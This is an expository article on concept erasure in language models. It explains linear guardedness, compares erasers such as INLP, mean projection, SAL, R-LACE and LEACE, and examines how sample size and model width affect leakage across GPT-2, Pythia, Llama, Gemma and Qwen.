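# Concept erasure across language models: model size, dropout and other training choices

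## What concept erasure is, and why results might differ between models

Concept erasure is a set of techniques for editing the numbers inside a running language model to remove information about a chosen property of the text, such as gender or part of speech. The property counts as erased when a classifier given only the edited numbers predicts it no better than a constant guess would. Researchers use erasure to keep sensitive attributes out of automated decisions, and to test whether a model relies on a property by removing it and observing what changes. They fit each eraser to one model, and models differ in size, training text and training method, so a finding about GPT-2, a model from 2019, may not hold for a model ten times larger.

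### Activations, concepts and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to each token's vector, partly from the vectors of other tokens, and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and one token's vector at one layer is called an activation. The length of an activation is the model's width, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 5,376 in Gemma 3 27B. An activation is therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions.

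To study how a language model represents gender, a researcher can collect thousands of sentences like "She repaired the engine before lunch" and "He repaired the engine before lunch", label each with the gender of its subject, and record the model's activations. Gender is then a concept, meaning a labelled property of the input. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable, so a set of two genders and a set of 28 professions are both concepts. They also distinguish social gender, which belongs to a person, from linguistic gender, which belongs to a word. The two mostly coincide in English pronouns, but French *la sentinelle* is feminine even when the sentry is a man. Bias in Bios, the collection of short biographies usually used to test gender erasure, has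 two labels for social gender.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations. A linear probe computes **Wx** + **b**, where **x** is the activation and the weights **W** and offset **b** are learned in training. With two classes, this reduces to one weighted sum, and the probe predicts "female" on one side of a threshold and "male" on the other. A linear probe's boundary is flat, while a nonlinear probe's can curve. The usual nonlinear probe is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that computes many weighted sums, passes each through a simple nonlinear function and combines the results. For example, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, use a two-layer MLP with 128 hidden units to measure what remains of the concept after erasure.

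The choice of probe affects what can be detected. Suppose the activations of male-subject sentences form a ball and those of female-subject sentences form a shell around it. Both groups have the same average and no flat boundary separates them, but an MLP can learn the curved one. A linear probe's failure may therefore mean only that a linear probe cannot recover the structure, a point that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes about probing in general. A powerful probe may instead learn the task itself, so its success may reveal little about what was already in the activations. One check is a control task, which assigns random labels to words and measures how well the probe learns them.

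"Nonlinear" also covers many classifiers, which can give different results. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports results for one eraser mainly with a five-layer MLP, then repeats the attack with a four-layer MLP, a support vector machine with curved boundaries and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On gender, these alternatives scored between 54.3% and 56.8%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. This is reassuring about those activations, but it doesn't rule out that another classifier would do better.

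### Removing a direction

The simplest way to erase a concept is to pick one direction in activation space and flatten everything along it. Let **d** be a vector of length one, for example the normalised weights of a linear gender probe. The edit is

**x′** = **x** − (**d** · **x**) **d**

The dot product **d** · **x** measures how far the activation extends along **d**, and the subtraction removes that component. In two dimensions, with **d** = (0.6, 0.8) and **x** = (3, 1), the dot product is 2.6 and the edited vector is (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with **d** is zero. After the edit, every activation lies in the subspace orthogonal to **d**, which is a line in this example and a 767-dimensional space in a model of width 768. A variant sets the coordinate along **d** to a typical value instead of zero. The LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, which is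 about erasing gender from GPT-2, used the median.

An eraser is any fitted function that makes such an edit, and its rank is the number of independent directions it removes. The original probe is useless after the edit, because its weighted sum now comes out the same for every sentence. That proves little. Gender may also be readable along other directions, so the fair test is a refitted probe, one trained afresh on the edited activations. Its accuracy above the majority-class baseline, in percentage points, is the leakage. If 53.7% of the biographies have the commoner label and a refitted probe scores 63.7%, the leakage is ten points. (Terms vary: Naowarat and colleagues use "leakage" for the accuracy itself.)

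Setting every activation to zero would eliminate leakage, but it would also erase all other information. Experiments therefore track a control concept, a property that should stay readable after erasure. In Bias in Bios, the control concept is the person's profession. Preserving it while erasing gender is hard because the two correlate strongly in the data.

### What erasure is for

A program that predicts people's professions from their biographies may predict the wrong profession for female surgeons if it has learned that surgeons are usually men. One remedy is to erase gender from the activations before the program makes its prediction. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced least-squares concept erasure, tests this remedy on BERT.

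The other use is to diagnose whether a model relies on a concept. For example, a researcher erases gender halfway through the network, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the model now writes "he" where "she" belongs. Amnesic probing, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is an early form of this test. *LEACE* applies the same approach to part of speech in larger models.

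Concept erasure is used as a diagnostic because a concept that a probe can read may still play no part in the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several reasons for this. The probe may pick up something that only correlates with the concept, as word frequency does with part of speech, or later layers may ignore information that an earlier layer holds. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes a case close to the running example. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a linear probe recovered the gender of the name at the end of a message with 71.7% accuracy, yet changing the name had no effect on the model's answers. The message's style was far easier to decode and did affect the answers.

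Even when a probe's concept matters to the model, the probe may give weight to the wrong features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many features and compared those that align with a truthfulness probe with those that drive the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that appeared in both rankings flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for an equal-sized set aligned only with the probe and 1% for random features.

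The reverse inference is sounder but conditional. A model cannot use information that its activations do not contain, so complete erasure would rule out use. But probes detect only information that they can extract. *LEACE* explains that failure by a whole family of classifiers shows that the model cannot use the concept only if the family is expressive enough relative to the model. The layers above the edit are nonlinear, so they might still be able to extract gender information even when every linear probe fails.

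### Three meanings of "holds on another model"

A claim that an erasure result "holds on Llama" may mean that the method works when refitted on Llama, that the size of some gap is similar, or that the already fitted eraser works on Llama without refitting. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim about erasure across models is that a method works when refitted to each one. Avitan and colleagues tested this by fitting new erasers at the middle layer of 13 language models, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, with the same settings throughout. They set each step as a fraction of the distance to neighbouring activations, because a fixed step moves a point much further in a Gemma model of width 5,376 than in a Qwen model of width 896. Their best method brought gender accuracy within half a point of the baseline on 12 of the 13 models when they allowed profession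 accuracy to fall by up to five points, but on only 3 when they allowed one point. Whether erasure works when refitted therefore depends on how much loss of profession accuracy one accepts.

People often confuse two gaps in concept erasure. The gap between methods is the difference in effect, at equal rank, between removing a trained classifier's direction and removing a direction found adversarially, by training the projection and a classifier against each other. The gap between adversaries is the difference between what linear and nonlinear probes recover from the same erased activations. A large gap of one kind doesn't imply that the other is large or small, because the first compares erasure methods and the second compares probes. Claiming that either gap differs between models requires measuring it in each model.

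There is good reason to doubt that such quantities stay constant across models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for category relations, such as a dolphin being a cetacean, in four Llama and Qwen models. They scored how often a linear readout found the right category, and how often swapping one category's direction for another's made the model favour the new category. For organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 on the readout and 0.65 on the swap, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12. The experiment substituted directions rather than erasing them, but it shows that a method can score well on the readout in both models and still fail on the swap in one of them.

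The most demanding test is to apply an eraser fitted on one model to another model without changing it. This is impossible between most pairs of models because their representations differ in width. An eraser fitted to representations of 768 numbers cannot be applied to representations of 1,600. Equal width does not help much either, because nothing makes two separately trained models store gender along the same direction. The test is more realistic between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which is the same network after further training on a narrower task, because the old direction may still be roughly right. Any such test also needs a baseline from new text within the original model, since the eraser can also fail there.

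### The models that recur

All the model families in the table have public weights, which erasure requires because the experimenter needs access to the model's internals. BERT, from Google, reads a passage in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. The others read left to right and predict the next token: GPT-2 from OpenAI, GPT-Neo and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, LLaMA from Meta, Gemma from Google and Qwen from Alibaba.

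The last column gives dropout, which sets a random fraction of a network's activations to zero at each training step. At a rate of 0.1, each activation has a one-in-ten chance of being set to zero. Engineers use dropout to keep the network from overfitting its training data, and normally switch it off once training ends.

| Family | Parameters | Activation width | Dropout in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
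| BERT | 110M, 340M | 768, 1,024 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 | 124M to 1.5B | 768 to 1,600 | 0.1 |
| GPT-Neo | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B | 768, 2,048, 2,560 | 0 (125M model) |
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 512 to 5,120 | 0 |
| LLaMA | 1B and 3B (Llama 3.2), 8B (Llama 3.1) | 3,072 (Llama 3.2 3B) | none reported (first LLaMA) |
| Gemma | 2B to 27B (Gemma 2), 1B to 27B (Gemma 3) | 5,376 (Gemma 3 27B) | unconfirmed |
| Qwen | 0.5B to 3B (Qwen2.5), 8B and 14B (Qwen3) | 896 (Qwen2.5 0.5B) | unconfirmed |

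Some entries are better supported than others. The BERT figures come from *BERT* (2018), and the Pythia figures from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The GPT-2 widths come from Mintlify's *gpt config*, and a copy of the largest model's settings on the model-hosting site Hugging Face confirms its width of 1,600. GPT-2's dropout rate of 0.1 appears in those settings and in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), which also notes that the first LLaMA paper reports no dropout. GPT-Neo's dropout rate of zero comes from a configuration file, also on Hugging Face, for a model derived from the 125M version, which is weaker evidence than a training log. The two larger GPT-Neo widths are inferred from Biderman and colleagues, who list those models as having the same architecture as Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B.

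Comparing results between models is risky because the models can differ in several ways at once. The smallest GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-Neo differ in dropout and have the same width and the same 12 layers, but they were also trained on different text, so dropout may not explain a difference in their results. Pythia is better suited to questions of size because its eight sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. Even in Pythia, a model with more parameters isn't always wider. The 1.0B and 1.4B models both have width 2,048, but the smaller has 16 layers and the larger has 24.

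Some results about erasure are theorems that hold for any distribution of activations, so the table is irrelevant to them. For these, the report needs to establish which results they are and whether they still hold on sentences that weren't used for fitting. Everything else has to be measured, including whether an adversarially found direction beats a classifier's direction by as much in other models as in GPT-2, how much gender an MLP can recover after linear erasure, and whether that amount grows with model size or width. Dropout could plausibly lead a network to keep spare copies of a concept, which would make one direction matter less, but testing this requires models that differ in little else. Another question is whether a concept stays erased during fine-tuning, with or without the eraser in place.

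## Linear guardedness: what is proved for every model

The central theorem of concept erasure gives the exact condition under which no linear probe can predict a concept. It applies to any set of labelled points, whichever model produced them.

### Scoring a guess

A set of vectors is linearly guarded if no linear classifier can use them to predict the concept better than a constant guess. What counts as better depends on how predictions are scored. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses accuracy, so the vectors are guarded if no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common class. *LEACE* uses expected loss instead. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction given the true label, and training a classifier means making the average penalty small.

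The *LEACE* definition covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, including squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. With a convex loss, the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. Suppose two sentences both have the true label 1, and a probe outputs 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Predicting the average, 0.5, for both sentences would give a squared error of 0.25 for each.

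A constant guess ignores the activation and outputs the same **b** every time. Its lowest possible expected loss is

L₀ = min over **b** of E[ℓ(**b**, Z)]

where ℓ is the loss, Z is the label and E is the average over the data. The activations X linearly guard the concept if, for every convex loss and every choice of **W** and **b**,

E[ℓ(**W**X + **b**, Z)] ≥ L₀

### The theorem and its proof

*LEACE* proves that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation. To guard gender in a set of biographies, for example, the average activation over the women's biographies must equal the average over the men's. The spread of the activations around those averages does not matter.

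An equivalent condition is that the cross-covariance matrix of activations and labels is zero. This matrix has one row per coordinate of the activation and one column per class, and each entry is the covariance between that coordinate and a 0/1 indicator for that class. The column for class j equals P(Z = j) times the difference between the mean of class j and the overall mean, so the matrix is zero only when all the class means are equal.

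To see why equal means are enough, assume that every class has mean **m**.

1. Take any linear probe and any convex loss. The probe's expected loss is the average of its losses within each class, weighted by how common the class is.
2. Within one class the label is fixed and only the probe's output varies. By Jensen's inequality, which extends the two-sentence example above to averages over any number of predictions, the average loss within the class is at least the loss at the class's average output.
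3. The probe is linear, so its average output over a class equals its output at the class mean.
4. Every class mean is **m**, so the average output is **Wm** + **b** for every class.
5. That output is a constant guess, whose expected loss is at least L₀. The probe's own loss is at least as high.

A nonlinear probe escapes at step 3, because its average output over a class depends on more than the class mean.

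The converse follows from one derivative. Consider logistic regression on a binary concept Z, which is 1 for a fraction p of the examples and 0 for the rest. The best constant guess is the probability p. At that guess, the derivative of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the probe's weights is E[(p − Z)X] = −p(1 − p)**D**, where X is the activation and **D** is the mean difference. If **D** isn't zero, a small weight along **D** lowers the loss, so the probe beats the constant. *LEACE* extends the argument to any number of classes.

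The proof assumes only that every class occurs and that the averages are finite, as they always are for a sample of recorded activations. It assumes nothing about the model's width, depth, dropout or training text.

### How many directions an eraser must remove

An eraser of the form **x′** = **Px** + **b** makes the class means equal exactly when **P** sends every difference between class means to zero. The differences among k means span at most k − 1 dimensions, so removing k − 1 directions is always enough, and a binary concept needs one. The count is the same in the smallest GPT-2 and in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have seven times as many dimensions.

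*Null It Out* inferred from experiments that the gender subspace of word vectors has dozens to hundreds of dimensions, because its method kept finding new directions that predicted gender. But by the theorem, removing one suitable direction leaves linear probes no information about gender in the same data, so the search was long because of the algorithm. In the *LEACE* experiment on 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17.

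### INLP: remove what a classifier uses

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, follows the most obvious plan.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. For a binary concept, this flattens the single direction **w** of the classifier's weights.
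3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than the majority class, or for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Return one projection that removes all the directions found.

Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so every round on a binary concept removes one more dimension. One round is rarely enough because the best direction for predicting a concept usually differs from the direction between the class means. A classifier's weights also depend on how coordinates vary together. They may subtract one coordinate from another to cancel shared noise, even if the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes.

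Another difficulty is the type of classifier. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a support vector machine, the classifier mainly used in *Null It Out*, places its boundary according to the points at the edges of the two classes. Most points may lie well inside their class and have no influence on the direction removed.

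### Mean projection and SAL: remove what the means differ by

Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose mean projection, which for a binary concept is very short.

1. Compute the mean activation of each class.
2. Subtract one from the other to get **D**.
3. Flatten every activation along **D**.

For n classes, the method uses n − 1 projections. Its 2022 presentation supported the choice of **D** with geometric reasoning and experiments but did not guarantee linear guardedness. The later *LEACE* theorem supplied that guarantee, because the class means coincide after the projection.

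Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), achieves the same result using the cross-covariance matrix.

1. Estimate the cross-covariance of activations and labels.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds orthogonal directions in activation space and ranks them by how strongly they covary with the labels.
3. Remove the top k directions and keep the rest.

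Shao and colleagues choose k, the number of directions to remove, so that the largest singular value is more than a set multiple of the largest one left in. *LEACE* shows that removing as many directions as the rank of the cross-covariance matrix guarantees linear guardedness. For a binary concept, the rank is one and the only direction is **D**, so SAL and mean projection are the same edit.

One of SAL's experiments seems to contradict this. On GloVe, an older collection with one fixed vector per word, removing the first direction left gender perfectly readable, and accuracy fell to 50.2% only when the second was removed too. The likely explanation is a lack of centring, since SAL's formula assumes that activations and labels both average zero. If neither does, and the labels have one 0/1 column per gender, the strongest direction can be close to the overall mean of the word vectors, which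 contains no information about gender. The mean difference then comes second. The number of directions reported for a method can thus depend on a preprocessing step.

### R-LACE: search for the direction adversarially

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up erasure as a game between a predictor with weights **θ** and an orthogonal projection **P** that removes k directions:

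min over **θ**, max over **P**, of the sum over n of ℓ(yₙ, g(**θ** · **Px**ₙ))

Here yₙ is the label of example n, and g converts a score into a prediction, such as a probability. Training adjusts the predictor's weights to reduce the loss and the projection to increase it.

The allowed projections are hard to search because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore relaxes the problem by also allowing weighted averages of projections. These form the Fantope, the set of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. An eigenvalue of 0.4, for example, shrinks the component along its direction to 40% of its length, whereas a projection would either keep the component or remove it.

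1. Start from a random predictor and a random matrix.
2. Hold the matrix fixed and adjust the predictor by gradient descent to lower the loss.
3. Hold the predictor fixed and adjust the matrix to raise the loss, moving it back to the nearest point of the Fantope after each adjustment.
4. Alternate for a set number of rounds.
5. Decompose the final matrix and delete the k directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives a true projection.

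This alternation may not find the game's equilibrium, but for a binary concept and k = 1, the guardedness theorem identifies the equilibrium projection without a search. No projection can raise the predictor's best loss above L₀, because the predictor can always make a constant guess. With cross-entropy, the best loss reaches L₀ only if the projection equalises the class means, and an orthogonal projection that removes one direction does this only when that direction is **D**. The exact solution of rank-one R-LACE is therefore mean projection in every model.

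*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* derives that, for squared error, the optimal direction to remove is the covariance between activations and labels, which is parallel to **D**. INLP instead removes the weights of the best regressor, which generally point in a different direction. In theory, this difference causes the gap between the methods, but the size of the gap depends on how the activations are distributed, so it has to be measured.

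### LEACE: read along one direction, subtract along another

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) also makes the class means equal, but with the smallest possible change. It has three stages.

1. Whiten the activations: subtract the overall mean **m** and multiply by **Σ**^(−1/2), where **Σ** is the covariance matrix. The cloud now has equal variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates.
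2. Find the part of each whitened activation that lies in the subspace correlated with the labels.
3. Unwhiten that part, by multiplying it by **Σ**^(1/2), and subtract it from the original activation.

For a binary concept the whole procedure reduces to one line. The covariance between activation and label is proportional to **D**, so after whitening the correlated subspace is the single direction **u** = **Σ**^(−1/2)**D**. The part of the whitened activation along **u** is

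**u** (**u** · **Σ**^(−1/2)(**x** − **m**)) / (**u** · **u**)

Now define **w** = **Σ**⁻¹**D**. Multiplying **u** by **Σ**^(1/2) gives **D** back. The dot product in the numerator becomes **w** · (**x** − **m**), and **u** · **u** becomes **w** · **D**. If **Σ** has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. The edit is therefore

**x′** = **x** − **D** (**w** · (**x** − **m**)) / (**w** · **D**)

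The vector **w** points along the weights of the linear classifier with the lowest squared error. LEACE measures how much of the concept an activation contains along **w**, as a probe would, and subtracts that amount along **D**, the direction in which the class means differ. INLP measures and subtracts along the direction of a classifier's weights, and mean projection does both along **D**.

A small data set from *LEACE* shows the difference. The first coordinate and the label are each +1 or −1 at random, and the second coordinate is the sum of the first coordinate and the label. Points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the label +1, while (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1. The overall mean is zero, **D** = (0, 2) and **w** = (−2, 2). *LEACE* derives the two edits that achieve guardedness, and the first round of INLP is easy to add.

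| Edit | (1, 2), label +1 | (−1, 0), label +1 | (1, 0), label −1 | (−1, −2), label −1 | Average squared change | Best refitted linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.5 | 3 of 4 correct |
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 of 4 correct |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 2 of 4 correct |

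INLP makes the smallest change in the first round but leaves the class means at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a refitted classifier can still use the difference between them to predict the label. A second round would collapse all four points to the origin, which would also destroy the first coordinate, even though it is unrelated to the label. Mean projection succeeds by setting the second coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, the best available guess at what the second would have been without the label.

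### In what sense the edit is the smallest

An orthogonal projection moves each point onto the remaining subspace at a right angle. LEACE moves points along **D** onto the subspace where **w** · (**x** − **m**) = 0. **D** is generally not perpendicular to that subspace, so the projection is called oblique.

A slanted move can be shorter than a perpendicular one because the two can end on different subspaces. The perpendicular move is the shortest way onto a given subspace, but guardedness requires only that the edit send **D** to zero, and the edited points can lie on any of several subspaces when it does. Mean projection always moves points onto the subspace perpendicular to **D**. LEACE moves them onto the subspace that minimises the average squared distance between original and edited activations, among all affine edits that achieve guardedness.

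The same edit also minimises every reweighted version of that distance, even those that count movement in some directions a thousand times more than in others. This is useful because researchers rarely know which directions the later layers are sensitive to.

LEACE's edit is the smallest only on average, so it may move a particular activation further than mean projection would. It is also the smallest only among erasers that apply the same affine formula to every activation. *LEACE* includes a variant, Oracle LEACE, which uses each text's true label to shift its activation by the difference between its class mean and the overall mean. This edit can be smaller, but it requires the label whenever the model runs.

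Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors, which orthogonal ones never do. When *LEACE* erased part of speech at every layer of a model, activations at some layers grew until the computation failed. *LEACE* fixed this by mixing its matrix with SAL's orthogonal projection just enough to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still achieves guardedness, because if two matrices each send **D** to zero, so does any weighted average of them.

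### What equal means leave open

The guarantee concerns loss, so a linear classifier can still predict gender more accurately than chance after erasure. Suppose one coordinate remains, and we have biographies of ten women and ten men. The coordinate is 1 for nine of the women and −9 for the tenth, and −1 for nine of the men and 9 for the tenth. Both groups have a mean of zero, so logistic regression fitted to these twenty points gives the coordinate no weight. Yet a threshold at zero classifies 18 of them correctly.

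Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, there are data sets for which, after any single projection, some linear classifier misclassifies at most m/d points, rounded up, where m is the size of the smaller class. With 7,680 points in the smaller class and 768 dimensions, that is at most ten mistakes. The construction is artificial, with one class bunched tightly together and the other spread over the corners of a simplex. It shows that no one-direction eraser can guarantee chance accuracy on every data set. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Probes are usually trained to minimise a convex loss, so training would not search for such a classifier.

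*Null It Out* raised a more practical concern, that gender might be unreadable over a whole data set but still readable among the nurses. Its workaround was to train each round's classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that erasing gender over the whole data set conflicts with erasing it within each profession. Consider biographies of nurses and surgeons, where the nurses are mostly women and the surgeons mostly men. Suppose that within each profession the women and the men have the same mean activation. The mean over all women is then weighted towards the nurses' mean, and the mean over all men towards the surgeons' mean. These two means can be equal only if nurses and surgeons have the same mean, in which case no linear probe can read profession either.

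In every model, if the concept and the task are associated, an eraser that achieves guardedness over the whole data set must either leave the concept linearly readable within some task class or remove the linear signal for the task. Gender and profession are associated in this way in Bias in Bios. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that most of the erasers tested on that data set left gender highly readable within professions, even though they met the linear criterion overall.

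Nonlinear probes can use any difference between the classes, not just a difference in means. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to probes that compute polynomials of degree N. The same Jensen argument works if the classes agree in all their moments up to order N, meaning the averages of products of up to N coordinates. For N = 1, the means must be equal. For N = 2, the covariances must match as well, which would rule out a ball of male-subject sentences inside a shell of female-subject ones. For arbitrary nonlinear probes, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses full statistical independence of activation and concept as its sufficient condition. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can achieve this independence in general without badly damaging the activations, since a network could in principle store a concept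 in encrypted form.

The theorem also applies only to the distribution whose class means the eraser equalises, which in practice is the sample used to fit it. As He and colleagues note, guardedness holds exactly on that sample, but new text has slightly different class means.

### Classifiers trained on erased activations

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that when a linear classifier is trained on guarded activations, for instance to predict profession, its predictions reveal little about gender if there are only two professions, but can reveal a lot if there are more.

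The analysis uses log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities. These are logistic regression for two classes and softmax classifiers for more. The information available to such models is defined as the cross-entropy of the best constant guess minus that of the best log-linear model. A representation is ε-guarded if this difference is below ε, so the definition allows for imperfect erasure.

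Suppose the downstream classifier has two outputs, "nurse" and "surgeon", and someone tries to guess gender from the output alone. They can either guess one gender for "nurse" and the other for "surgeon", or ignore the output. Either way, the guess follows a linear boundary in the erased activations, so it can do no better than the best linear gender classifier applied directly to those activations. The formal theorem covers a simplified family of models whose probabilities can take only two values, δ and 1 − δ. Within that family, if the activations are ε-guarded, the downstream label reveals less than ε about gender.

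The result also has a version for accuracy, which matters because low information doesn't imply low accuracy. A model that always gives the correct gender a probability of 50.1% has almost the same cross-entropy as a coin flip, but it is right every time. If men and women are equally common and no linear probe exceeds chance accuracy by ε or more, the downstream predictions for men and women differ by at most 4ε, summed over the two outputs, or 2ε for each output. With probes limited to 52% accuracy, ε is 0.02, so the shares of men and women labelled "surgeon" can differ by at most four percentage points.

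The argument fails for classifiers with three or more outputs. For example, if women's biographies lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers, both means are at the origin, so the data are linearly guarded. A softmax classifier can still have four outputs, one for each quadrant, with weight vectors that point into the corners. Each of its scores is linear, but the highest score identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines gender. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same construction works whenever a set of linear boundaries divides the space into regions that each contain only one gender. The result matters for language models because their last layer is a softmax classifier with one output for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier work had argued that because this layer was linear, it could not recover an erased concept.

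To test whether real activations allow this, Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of Bias in Bios. Linear probes then scored at most two points above the majority baseline. For 15 pairs of professions, ordinary two-way profession classifiers revealed little about gender. When they instead trained the intermediate classifier to pass gender on, four to eight outputs were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. That experiment shows that a multiclass classifier can extract the information, but not that one trained to predict professions would do so.

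*LEACE* reports a result closer to ordinary use. Within each profession, it compares how often a classifier correctly predicts the profession for women and for men, then combines the differences into one gap. Erasing gender from BERT's representations reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. After the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. The softmax effect could explain this increase, because the refitted classifier had many outputs. Gender information left within professions could also explain it, because the gap is measured within each profession, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

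## From the fitting sample to new text

*LEACE* describes the usual procedure, in which a researcher fits an eraser on labelled examples and then applies it to unlabelled ones. Because class means vary a little from sample to sample, the removed direction differs slightly from the right one for the new texts, and part of the true difference between the classes remains. How much remains depends largely on the number of fitting examples relative to the model's width. Larger models are usually wider, so a researcher who fits every eraser on the same number of texts can mistake sampling error for an effect of model size.

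### An illustration: one concept at three widths

The calculation below uses invented activations, but its sample size and range of widths come from Avitan and colleagues, who fitted their erasers on 7,200 texts for each of 13 language models. The models' widths ranged from 896 to 5,376.

Suppose half of the 7,200 texts are about women and half about men. Within each class, the whitened activations are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The squared distance between the true class means is 17 at every width, so before erasure the best linear classifier is right about 98% of the time in every model. Assume the covariance is known exactly, so the only error comes from estimating the class means.

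1. Each class mean averages n/2 activations, where n is the number of fitting examples. Its error has variance 2/n in each coordinate.
2. The estimated mean difference combines the errors of two class means, so its error has variance 4/n in each coordinate. Over d coordinates, the expected squared error is 4d/n.
3. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to the true mean difference. The squared length of the estimate is therefore about 17 + 4d/n, and the estimate points slightly away from the truth.
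4. The eraser removes the estimated direction. The squared distance that remains between the true class means is r² = 17 × (4d/n) / (17 + 4d/n).
5. For two such clouds at distance r, the best linear classifier is right with probability Φ(r/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Width | Squared error of the estimated mean difference | Best linear classifier on new texts | Probe fitted on another 7,200 texts | Probe fitted on the eraser's own texts |
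|---|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 0.50 | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| 2,048 | 1.14 | 70% | 64% | 50% |
| 5,376 | 2.99 | 79% | 71% | 50% |

For the best classifier, leakage is 14 points in the narrowest model and 29 in the widest, even though the concept is equally strong in both and occupies exactly one direction in each. The higher leakage therefore does not mean that the widest model stores gender more redundantly.

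The fourth column is lower than the third because a real probe has to estimate the surviving difference from its own limited sample. This second error hides part of the leakage, especially in the wide model, so a small probe-training set can make erasure look more complete in a wide model than it is. The figures assume a probe that is also given the covariance and assigns each activation to the nearer class mean.

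LEACE and mean projection both remove only the estimated mean difference, so the best linear classifier can recover the same amount of information about the concept after either edit. This holds even if LEACE's covariance estimate is poor, so assuming a known covariance matters little for this comparison.

The assumption of equal variance matters more, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A probe with a penalty on large weights makes little use of low-variance directions. The calculation treats all directions as equally usable, so it may overstate what an ordinary probe would find in a real model.

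He and colleagues derive the same rate for any class balance. If a fraction p of the n fitting examples has the concept and the classes are far apart relative to the error, the squared distance that remains between them is about (d − 1)/(n p(1 − p)), or close to 4d/n for balanced classes. This does not depend on their original distance. Imbalance increases the remaining distance because a rare class has too few examples to estimate its mean well, however large the other class is. With 10,000 examples, of which 100 belong to the rare class, the formula gives about the same error as with 400 balanced examples.

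### Simulated and real activations

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, simulated a concept that had one direction by construction. They drew random vectors with 1,024 independent coordinates and labelled each by the sign of its first coordinate. They then estimated the difference between the two classes' means from a sample, projected it out, trained a new probe on 2,000 other vectors and tested it on 2,000 more.

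The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When they fitted the eraser on 100 vectors, the new probe scored 0.881. The score fell to 0.754 with 1,000 vectors and was still 0.572 with 8,000. When they removed the true direction instead of the estimated one, the score was 0.499.

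Researchers who remove one direction and can still read the concept often conclude that it occupies several directions. In the simulation, that conclusion is false at every sample size.

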